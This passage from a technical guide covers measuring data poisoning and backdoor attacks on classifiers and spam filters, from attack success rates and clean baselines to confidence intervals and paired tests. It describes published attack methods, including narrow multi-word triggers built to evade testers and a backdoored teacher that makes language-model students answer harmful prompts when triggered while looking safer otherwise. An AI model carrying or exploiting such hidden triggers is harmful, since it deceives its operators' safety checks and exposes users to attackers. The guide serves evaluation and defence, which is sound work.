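and flags the k groups with the smallest values. If the groups are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups is at most q. With 200 groups and q = 10%, the tester flags at least ten groups if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.005 or less. This is suitable for deciding which groups to investigate, while the stricter correction is better for a rule that blocks a release.

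When groups overlap, one cluster of misclassified messages can make several groups look damaged. A permutation test takes this into account. The tester randomly swaps or keeps the two models' answers for each message, then recalculates the largest difference in any group. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large that difference tends to be by chance. The test doesn't cover variation between training runs, so the tester should also compare the reference models with one another.

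The most dependable approach is to search one part of the trusted data for suspicious groups, then test those groups on another part. If the search yields ten groups, the second test needs to correct for only ten comparisons, and the tester can collect extra messages from those groups. Testing them on the same data would repeat the selection problem in Jagielski and colleagues' results.

### Why average success over random targets misleads

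An attacker may want only one item misclassified. Studies of such attacks usually pick target items at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this average is misleading because some targets are much harder to attack than others.

One study tested whether poisoning could make a network misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes. The main attack, gradient matching, makes barely visible changes to 1% of the training images and leaves their labels unchanged. The researchers trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight models for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

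To predict difficulty without running an attack, the researchers train clean models from M random starting points and test the target image after each of N passes through the training data. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these tests in which the model gives the right answer:

EPA = correct answers / (M × N)

The CIFAR-10 experiments used M = 100 and N = 40, or 4,000 tests per image. If the true label is unknown, the dominant prediction score (DPS) uses the model's most frequent prediction instead.

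Two other measures also depend on which wrong answer the attacker wants. Poisoning distance, written δ, is the smallest single change to a clean model's parameters w, in the direction that most favours the attacker's answer, that makes the model give that answer to image x:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = attacker's answer}

where g is the gradient of the loss for that answer. The budget bound, τ, estimates how much poison training would need to reach the changed parameters, given how strongly the clean data pull against them. It is a necessary condition for reaching those particular parameters, so an attack that reaches different ones might need less.

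The main experiment used the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes. Each of these 1,000 images was paired with nine wrong classes over eight training runs, for a total of 72,000 attacks. The table includes results from that experiment and from smaller ones. In transfer learning, the network keeps features learned from other images and trains only a new final layer.

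| Experiment | Success on highest-EPA images | Success on lowest-EPA images |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, 1% poison | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Dogs, 1% poison | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Dogs, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Transfer learning, feature collision attack | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Transfer learning, bullseye polytope attack | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| TinyImageNet, one pair of classes, 0.05% poison | 65.6% | 25.0% |

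Clean models often misclassify low-EPA images, which could inflate the attack's apparent success. But a clean model assigns each image to only one class, so this error can account for at most one of the nine wrong classes, or 11 percentage points of the average, while the gap for planes is 46.5 points. The gap also remained in the transfer learning tests, where the researchers used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

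EPA is much less useful for ordinary targets than for these extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, and DPS's was −0.095, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The correlations were stronger for bullseye polytope, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, EPA did not consistently predict difficulty. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the models to learn stable answers. When they compared the easiest and hardest wrong answers for each CIFAR-10 class, δ and τ each ranked the two in the wrong order for two of the ten classes.

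The researchers recommend measuring attacks on the hardest targets, which is a demanding test of an attack. Someone assessing a defence also needs results for the easy targets, because an attacker who can choose among many items will choose those, while one who wants to block a particular bid has to target that bid, whether it is easy or hard. A report should therefore show the whole distribution of success rates as well as the average.

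A tester can also use clean models to judge a single wrong answer. If the suspect model flags a harmless message that 20 out of 20 clean models classify correctly, the error deserves investigation. If only 12 of the 20 classify it correctly, the error is unremarkable.

### Malware detectors with individual targets

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* reports results for both individual targets and batches. The individual targets were the ransomware program WannaCry and the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus software. The researchers tested eight detectors with labels from either Microsoft Defender or 13 antivirus engines combined. With either source of labels, the smallest amount of poison caused four detectors to miss WannaCry and five or six to flag the Kaspersky program. At the largest amount, all eight misclassified both programs.

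The batch tests used 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly. The last two columns show the average share of targets that the eight detectors misclassified.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data per target | Share for all 60 targets | Misclassified, Defender labels | Misclassified, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
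| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* reports in its abstract a 92.08% success rate with poison equal to 0.06% of the training data per target. That result comes from a batch of 60 targets, which together required poison equal to 3.71% of the training data, so it does not show that 0.06% alone would achieve the same rate. The tests on individual targets did use that little poison, but they covered only two programs.

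Average F1 on clean test files was 97.43% without poison and at least 97.28% in every poisoned setting, averaged over the five amounts of poison. The small difference is unsurprising, because misclassifying all 60 targets in a test set of about 48,000 files would lower a detector's accuracy by only about 0.12 percentage points.

Individual detectors also varied widely around the averages. At the smallest amount of poison with Defender labels, one detector misclassified all 60 targets and another misclassified 14. Under the 13-engine labels, one detector's errors fell from 58 targets to 42 when the poison doubled, then rose to 52 when it doubled again. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs affect the results, so repeated runs would give a better estimate of how much poison an attack needs.

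### Groups that no one measures

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully annotated validation set might expose subpopulation poisoning, but note that the defender would need to know which groups an attacker might choose. Dividing the data more finely doesn't fully solve this. When the researchers divided their data into 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set, so their error rates couldn't be measured.

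A confusion matrix also misses undeclared classes, like the one in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, because it has no row for them. Automatic search can't find such a class either if the data contain no examples of it.

Items with a backdoor trigger are an extreme case. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes them as a subpopulation that the attacker constructs, so a tester has to create them by adding candidate triggers to ordinary items.

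## Testing for a hidden trigger

The basic test for a known or guessed trigger is to add it to ordinary items and measure the attack success rate (ASR). This rate is easy to misread because a model without a backdoor can also have a high ASR, and one kind of clean model reaches 100%.

### Which items and answers count

Write t for the attacker's answer, T(x) for item x with the trigger added, and M for the number of test items whose true class is not t. Then

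ASR = (number of these items for which f(T(x)) = t) / M

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) gives this formula, and *BITE* (2022), another study of triggers in text, follows the same rule. Items that truly belong to class t don't count, because a model that assigns them to t is simply right. Suppose a tester includes them anyway, they make up a share s of the test set, and the model classifies all of them correctly. The reported rate is then

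s + (1 − s) × ASR

Including inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class inflates the attack success rate (ASR). A clean model with a true ASR of zero would score 50% on a balanced test with two classes and 10% on one with ten. The error is small when there are many classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested face recognition on 1,283 people, so including photographs of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate could hardly have changed their results.

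In the example filter, the attacker wants harmful messages to pass, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus the detection rate on harmful messages that contain the trigger. The ASR changes with the filter's threshold, so the report should state the threshold used.

Counting only the class under attack, as Dey and Islam do, can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a trigger made the classifier label 99.7% of trucks as deer and had no effect on other classes. The ASR would be 99.7% over the 1,000 test images of trucks, but only about 11% over all 9,000 test images that aren't deer.

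An attack can count as successful either when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer or when it gives any wrong answer. These definitions are equivalent with two classes, but with more they can produce very different attack success rates (ASR). Suppose a mail filter receives 100 phishing messages with a trigger and labels 60 as spam, 30 as legitimate and 10 as phishing. Its ASR is 90% if any error counts, but 30% if the attacker needs the messages to reach the inbox. Counting any error also tends to raise the ASR of clean models, because a patch that hides part of a picture will cause some mistakes even if the model hasn't been poisoned.

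Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if their face recogniser gave the target person a probability above 0.85. They treated anything lower as "not sure". For models that write text, there may be no fixed answer to look for. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, count any response that fulfils a harmful request as a success. A person or another model then has to judge each response, and wrong judgements add to the measured rate.

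### Comparing two models with and without the trigger

A filter that passes every message has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for any trigger, even if nobody planted one. To distinguish this case from a planted trigger, evaluators can run the suspect model and a reference model on the same harmful messages, once with the trigger and once without.

| Harmful messages passed | Without trigger | With trigger | Change |
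|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Suspect A | 11% | 98% | +87 points |
| Suspect B | 95% | 96% | +1 point |

Subtracting the reference model's change from the suspect's gives the part of the effect that is peculiar to the suspect:

(suspect with trigger − suspect without) − (reference with trigger − reference without)

The difference is 87 − 2 = 85 points for suspect A, which is strong evidence of a backdoor, and 1 − 2 = −1 point for suspect B. Suspect B passes nearly every harmful message with or without the trigger, as the poisoned vehicle network did with trucks. Either its rule has collapsed or its threshold is far too high, and its scores would show which.

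Leaving out any of the four cells can hide the distinction. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler measure, the attack success rate difference (ASRD), which compares a poisoned and a clean model on triggered items only. The ASRD would be 98 − 12 = 86 points for suspect A and 96 − 12 = 84 for suspect B, so it doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a collapsed rule. Comparing each suspect only with itself, with and without the trigger, would separate A from B, but it would wrongly attribute the effect of any trigger that also fools clean models to the poison.

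Suspect B could still have a backdoor despite its result. It already passes 95% of harmful messages without the trigger, so the trigger can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Testing only the messages that a suspect flags without the trigger doesn't help much. Out of 100 harmful messages, that would leave 89 for suspect A but only five for suspect B, and anywhere from one to all five of those could pass with the trigger added. If a new threshold restores some of suspect B's ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones, the tester should repeat the comparison at that threshold.

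Luo and colleagues tested language models on prompts with and without a trigger. They used a backdoored teacher model to train initially clean student models to refuse harmful requests, and included the trigger in a small share of the training prompts. When that share was 3%, a student with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to about 67% of harmful prompts with the trigger and to fewer than 5% of the same prompts without it. Without the trigger, the student was safer than before this training, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

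The researchers compare the trained student with the same student before training. A student trained in the same way by a clean teacher would be a closer comparison, because it would show whether the training itself changes how a model reacts to the trigger. Testing the final version of the model is also important. With only ten poisoned prompts, the same student's rate with the trigger rose from near zero after eight passes through the data to about 67% after sixteen.

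### Triggers that fool clean models

The cell for the reference model with the trigger is the clean floor, the success rate that ordinary error produces. In the example it is 12%. For some triggers it is much higher, as Shen and colleagues found when they ran published text attacks against models trained on clean data. These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model that they trained further to classify texts:

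| Trigger | Texts | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| A particular sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Rewriting in the style of the Bible | Film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Rewriting in the style of song lyrics | Hate speech data | 90.8% | 90.9% | 0.2 |

The last attack has a success rate above 90%, and almost none of it comes from the poison. One reason is that the rewritten texts no longer resemble the training data. Shen and colleagues estimate that this was true of 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry. Rewriting can also change what a text means. If a negative review becomes a positive one, a model that classifies it as positive is correct, but the tester counts this as a successful attack. People should therefore check a sample of the triggered items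 to make sure the original labels still apply.

A high floor means that even a clean filter passes most rewritten harmful messages, so anyone who rewrites them can usually get past it. This weakness is different from a backdoor, and replacing a poisoned model with a clean one won't fix it.

Even with a trigger that doesn't change the meaning, the floor depends on which two classes are involved. Dey and Islam measured it by training a network on correct labels and then adding the trigger to test images. This clean network classified 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats. A success rate of 6% would therefore be ordinary confusion for dogs and cats, but 60 times the floor for trucks and deer.

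Floors also change how well a defence appears to work. The researchers' own defence checks the labels before training. It compares each image with typical images of each class, using features from a public image model that was not trained on these labels, and deletes images that clearly fit another class better than their labelled one. The researchers then retrained the network on the remaining images.

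| | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Success rate without a defence | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Success rate after the audit | 0.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of the excess over the floor that remains | 0.1% | 20.5% |

For trucks, the audit left no measurable attack. For dogs and cats, Dey and Islam say that about a quarter of the attack survives, but after subtracting the floor it is nearer a fifth. Even a fifth may be slightly too high, because the audit deleted 2,728 images, including some correctly labelled ones, and losing them could make the retrained network confuse dogs and cats more often. A clean-label network trained with the same number of images removed would give a fairer floor.

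The study's two measures, clean accuracy and success on triggered images, omit one of the four cells, which is how often the poisoned network calls ordinary dogs cats. This rate could be substantial, because the attack changed the labels of 1,416 of the 5,000 training images of dogs. Clean accuracy gives a rough limit. It fell by 3.2 points, and dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so if accuracy on the other classes didn't improve, accuracy on dogs fell by at most about 32 points. If we add the floor of roughly 6%, the network would call at most about 38% of ordinary dogs cats, compared with 94.7% of triggered ones, so most of the effect must then come from the trigger.

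A score for finding bad labels can fail to show whether the trigger still works after retraining. Confident Learning, an existing tool, ranked the changed dog and cat labels slightly better than the audit did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.959 against 0.951. But when both tools deleted the same number of images, the retrained network still gave the attacker's answer for 67.3% of triggered dogs after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. The area under the curve covers the entire ranking, whereas the deletions come only from the top of it. However, the audit found only 1.4% of the label changes when a simulated attacker chose ones that would look normal to it.

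### Wrong and nearly right triggers

A real backdoor should respond to its own trigger more than to other patterns of the same sort. Chen and colleagues tested this with a measure they called the attack success rate with a wrong key. They poisoned face recognisers so that a particular pair of glasses made the model identify the wearer as the target person, then tested the models on faces with different glasses. They excluded photographs of the target person and counted any match to that person as a success, even below the 0.85 probability they otherwise required. The rate was 0% in every experiment.

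This helps an attacker, because strangers won't trigger the backdoor by accident. It also gives a tester a useful control. If any glasses made the model choose the same person, the cause might be that the model recognises faces badly when something covers the eyes, rather than a backdoor.

The right trigger can also fail if it is too faint. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a random pattern blended into the whole photograph. The same poisoned model gave the attacker's answer for 1.8% of faces when the pattern made up a tenth of the image, 53.7% when it made up a fifth, and 97.4% when it made up half. Because the measured success rate of a backdoor can vary this much, a report has to state how strongly the tester applied the trigger.

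A trigger's position and the camera angle can also affect whether an attack works. When Dey and Islam tried to reproduce an attack that used a small patch, it succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with the published 99.9%, although clean accuracy was almost identical to the published value. They had put the patch in one corner of the image, whereas the published attack used all four. Chen and colleagues photographed five people wearing real glasses from five angles each, and the backdoor worked on every photograph of some people but failed on some photographs of others. Results from edited images may therefore be a poor guide to how well a trigger works in front of a camera.

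Attackers can also make a backdoor narrow on purpose. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on text classifiers that fires only if all of several trigger words appear. The training data also includes correctly labeled texts that contain all but one of the words, so the model learns to ignore incomplete sets. A tester who guessed two words out of three would see nothing unusual.

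When the trigger is known, near misses are also worth testing. The tester can remove one word, move the patch, weaken it or change its colour, and record how often the attack still succeeds. A backdoor that fires on many variants puts the operator at risk from more people, but it is also easier to find.

### Harmless items and classes the attacker did not choose

The standard attack success rate (ASR) leaves out items that already belong to the attacker's class, but they are worth testing separately. Suppose two poisoned filters each pass 98% of harmful messages that contain the trigger. In the first, the trigger makes the filter pass any message, so the false positive rate on harmless messages that contain it falls from 1% to nearly zero. In the second, the trigger reverses the answer, as in the attack with several trigger words, so the filter flags nearly all harmless messages that contain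 it. The two filters have the same ASR, but the second is more likely to be noticed, because if its trigger is a phrase that people use in ordinary mail, they will complain that their messages have disappeared.

If a classifier has more than two classes, a trigger can also affect items the attacker had no interest in. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) poisoned image classifiers so that a barely visible pattern made them classify cars as trucks. They then added the pattern to images from each of the other eight classes and measured the share classified as trucks, which they named the class collateral damage rate. They trained 25 classifiers with each of two kinds of pattern, which gave 200 rates per kind. Jagielski and colleagues use "collateral damage" differently, to mean the rise in errors outside the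 attacked group when no trigger is present.

The attacks succeeded on about 97% to 98% of car images and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Many of the classifiers also labeled a large share of another class as "truck" when the same pattern was added, an effect called collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to some classes sharing features with cars, and to the model not having learned to limit the trigger to cars. Their detector misidentified the class under attack in several cases, and each wrongly identified class had a collateral damage rate above 88.4%.

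Each of these rates needs its own clean baseline, since a clean model might already mistake some kinds of image for trucks more often than others. Ordinary confusion could explain a rate of 5%, but not one of 88%. The detector looks for pairs of classes where a small change to the images changes the model's answer, and it makes a related correction by adding an allowance for pairs that the model confuses anyway.

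Spill-over can help a tester who knows the pattern but not which class the attacker meant it for, because trying the pattern on any similar class may reveal the backdoor. But finding nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects untested classes. The tester should report the rate for each class, not just the average.

### Other triggers that work on the same model

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argue in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that patterns other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, and that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can find one that controls it. Measuring only the planted trigger would miss these patterns. To find them, they altered images until a smoothed version of the classifier misread them, looked for conspicuous patches of colour in the results, and tried those patches as triggers. They did this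 without using the training data or the original trigger. The table gives success rates on five-class classifiers poisoned by three published methods.

| Poisoning method | Planted trigger | Alternative trigger | Random patches from the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

In each row, the planted trigger's success rate understates how exposed the model is. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, though. The 89.2% is for the best of several patches the researchers made for that classifier, and they chose it using the same 200 test images they measured it on. The planted triggers were also fairly weak, and it would be hard for an alternative to beat a trigger that already worked 99% of the time.

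A stronger objection is that people can make patches that fool clean classifiers too. Sun and colleagues tried their method on clean classifiers and found low error rates. They also ran a small study in which five people with only basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on a collection of clean and poisoned models. Their triggers worked 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones, so the difference comes from the poisoning and not from the patches alone. The method relies on a person to spot suspicious regions, and the researchers say they may be better at this than other people. It also covers only patch triggers, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors that respond to a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole image.

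A model may still have a hidden trigger after it has been repaired. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to poisoned image classifiers and reduced the known trigger's success rate to chance. Other patterns still produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the defences disabled one trigger but left the backdoor in place.

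This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because each of their alternative triggers is a small change computed for one particular image. Clean networks are often vulnerable to such changes too, and the researchers report that a standard method for finding them, which doesn't use the backdoor, did about as well as their own. To tell whether a trigger exploits the backdoor or an ordinary vulnerability, they take the network's average internal representation of images with the original trigger, subtract the average without it, and call the result the backdoor direction. An alternative trigger that moves the representations of images in this direction presumably exploits the backdoor.

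That isn't conclusive, because part of the backdoor direction may be the direction of the target class, in which case any change that makes the network choose that class would move images along it. Abad and colleagues also define the backdoor region as every internal representation that the network assigns to the attacker's class, which would include ordinary mistakes. The two-by-two comparison is a more direct test because it runs the same search on a clean reference model and measures how often it succeeds. If the search succeeds 90% of the time on both models, the repaired one is no worse than the clean one.

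A low success rate on the known trigger shows that this trigger no longer works on the repaired model. That rate is a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed, so the tester should also report which other patterns they tried.

### When the tester doesn't know the trigger

Almost all the success rates above come from researchers who planted the trigger themselves, so they can fill in every cell of the two-by-two table. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can fill in the table only for patterns they guess.

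Guessing the trigger can be worthwhile if there are clues to narrow the possibilities, such as odd phrases in user reports or a mark that keeps appearing on wrongly labelled training images. If a guessed pattern raises the suspect model's rate by 85 points more than the reference model's, the auditor has found a serious fault, even if the pattern isn't the attacker's trigger. After trying many patterns, the auditor should confirm the best one on fresh items.

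Finding no trigger is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the number of possible triggers is enormous. Suppose an attacker picks three trigger words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the backdoor fires only when all three appear. Testing all of the roughly 167 billion possible sets would take more than five years at a thousand per second, and that covers only one message and one kind of trigger. Putting hundreds of candidate words into each message would cover the sets faster, but the messages would be so strange that even a clean model would answer them unreliably.

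*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) summarises proofs that, for certain simple networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the model's parameters.

An auditor's report should therefore list the patterns tried, how and where the auditor applied them, the items used, and the highest rate found alongside its clean floor. The evidence can support the claim that "none of these 500 phrases raised the pass rate by more than two points above the reference model's change", but not the claim that "the model has no backdoor". To test more than guessed patterns, the auditor needs a tool that searches for unknown triggers, and has to know how often that tool is wrong.

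## How many test items and training runs a conclusion needs

All the rates in an evaluation depend partly on chance. A tester who used other messages, or trained the model again, would get somewhat different numbers. Four things can vary:

- **Test items.** Another sample of messages would contain easier or harder ones.
- **Poisoned examples.** A simulated attacker who mislabels 48 trucks at random could have picked a different 48.
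- **Training runs.** The random starting point and the order of the data affect the finished model.
- **Attack designs.** Researchers try the attacks they know of, and a real attacker may use another.

More test items reduce only the uncertainty about the particular filter being tested. Running 100,000 messages through one trained filter measures that filter very precisely, but doesn't show how much the next one will differ if the developer repeats the training. Nobody draws attack designs at random from a known population, so no confidence interval covers an attack that nobody tried.

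The sources of variation that matter depend on the claim. "This filter catches 90% of attacks" requires enough test items. "This filter is worse than a clean one" also requires several reference models, and "this training procedure tolerates 400 poisoned messages" requires several poisoned runs, each with newly drawn poison. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist with an item for authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture.

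### Confidence intervals for one rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of items. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in poisoning tests. The poisoned vehicle network's 94.87% matches 37 trucks out of 39. For that result, the formula gives an interval of 87.9% to 101.8%, which extends above the maximum possible rate of 100%.

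NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson interval for nearly all sample sizes and rates:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 37/39 and n = 39,

(0.9487 + 0.0493 ± 0.0850) / 1.0985 = 83.1% to 98.6%

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 83% to 99%. For very small samples or very few errors, the handbook also describes an exact interval based on the binomial distribution. Here, that interval is 82.7% to 99.4%.

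This interval accounts for the choice of trucks but not the choice of training run. *Poisoned Acoustics* reports a different interval, 88.4% to 100%, for an average of 95.7% over three runs. The usual formula for a mean of three results gives these figures if the runs misclassified 36, 38 and 38 of 39 trucks, except that its upper limit is 103.1%, which was evidently cut to 100%. The interval reflects variation between runs, but if all three used the same test trucks, it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 39 of them.

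The tester also has to decide what the rate should describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same item has no sampling error on a fixed set, so its rate on those 39 trucks is exactly 37 out of 39, or about 94.87%. The Wilson interval is for the wider population, which is what an operator usually cares about.

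McGrath and Burke (2024) emphasise in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that, for rare errors, an interval's width relative to the rate matters more than its absolute width. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the Wilson interval for its false positive rate is 0.54% to 1.83%. That interval is only 1.3 percentage points wide, but an operator would have more than three times as many false alarms to investigate if the true rate were at the upper limit rather than the lower one.

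### What zero errors can support

Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless messages. If its true false positive rate were π, the probability of this result would be (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For large n, it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

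| Harmless messages, none flagged | Exact upper bound on FPR | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Zero false alarms on 3,000 harmless messages supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. A classifier with a rate just under that would still raise nearly 1,000 false alarms a day if it screened a million harmless messages daily.

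Carter and Woolson also use the bound to plan how many items to test. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below π₀, a tester must run at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − π₀) items and see no errors. Axelsson's intrusion detector needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take roughly 300,000 harmless records with no false positives.

The same bound applies to missed attacks and to triggers. If a filter catches all 30 harmful messages in one language, its detection rate there could still be as low as 90.5%. If it also catches all 50 harmful messages containing a candidate trigger, the attack success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Carter and Woolson cite an earlier warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

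### Related items and repeated answers

These formulas assume independent items, but messages from one spam campaign tend to get the same verdict. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a method from the social sciences to this problem. The standard error, which is the typical sampling error of an average, gets an extra term for items that belong together:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

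Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's language models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Effective sample size falls with the square of that ratio, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, with 3,498 questions in 1,045 clusters, the ratio was 1.10. The number of clusters alone therefore doesn't determine how much precision is lost.

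The clustered formula doesn't help when there are no errors, because every term is zero. A cautious tester can then count clusters instead of items. If the 3,000 harmless messages came from 60 newsletters, and all messages from the same newsletter received the same verdict, the upper bound would be 4.9% instead of 0.1%.

Some classifiers are language models that may answer the same question differently on each try. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise but doesn't make up for having few questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repetition would help little, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Treating the 1,980 answers as independent items would make the result look much more precise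 than it is.

### Sample size for comparing two rates

The number of test items should depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of that size if it exists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to balance power against cost when choosing the number of items and trials.

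For two models tested on separate samples, Zarathu's *2 sided equality* gives a standard formula. With equal samples it reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. To tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

harmless messages for each model. The next table applies the formula to other differences.

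| Reference model | Suspect model | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| FPR 1% | FPR 1.5% | 7,700 harmless |
| FPR 1% | FPR 2% | 2,300 harmless |
| FPR 1% | FPR 5% | 280 harmless |
| Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 85% | 680 harmful |
| Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 80% | 200 harmful |

The third row is a rough estimate, because the formula relies on a normal approximation and the reference model would raise only about three false alarms. Detecting a difference half as large usually requires about four times as many items. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample would need about 68,000 messages to include 680 harmful ones, so testers normally have to collect harmful messages separately.

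If the size of the test set is fixed, the tester can calculate the smallest rise in error rate that it is likely to detect. A test with a thousand harmless messages per model can detect a rise from 1% to about 2.7%, but would often miss a smaller one.

Overall accuracy is an inefficient measure of damage to one class because it requires many more test items than testing that class directly. If a class makes up 3% of the test set, its complete failure can lower accuracy by at most three points. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference in average score takes 969 independent questions, even when both models answer the same ones. A few dozen members of the class would reveal the same failure if the reference model recognises most members of that class.

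### Running both models on the same items

Two models tested on the same messages find many of the same ones hard. Comparing their answers message by message removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Suppose a reference model flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages and a suspect model flags 20:

| | Suspect flags | Suspect passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference flags | 8 | 2 |
| Reference passes | 12 | 978 |

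If these were two separate samples of 1,000, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). But the samples are the same, and 986 messages received the same answer from both models, so they give no information about which model raises more false alarms. McNemar's test uses only the messages whose answers changed. Write b for the number that only the suspect flags and c for the number that only the reference flags. If neither model is more prone to false alarms, each changed answer is equally likely to go either way, and

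χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

should be small. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich preferred this test to comparing two proportions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written text, uses a slightly corrected version of χ² when at least 25 answers changed and an exact calculation when fewer did. Here b + c is 14, so the tester needs the exact version. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 coin tosses, in either direction, is 1.3%. The same counts that looked inconclusive as separate samples are now fairly strong evidence.

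*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the power of this test depends on the size of the test set, the difference in accuracy and how often the models agree. Write d for the share of messages on which the models disagree and Δ for the difference between their rates. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes, for yes-or-no answers,

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

For false positive rates of 1% and 2%, Δ is 0.01.

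| Relation between the two models' false alarms | Disagreement d | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect flags everything the reference flags, and more | 1.0% | 780 |
| As in the example | 1.4% | 1,090 |
| Half of the reference's false alarms are shared | 2.0% | 1,560 |
| Unrelated | 2.96% | 2,320 |

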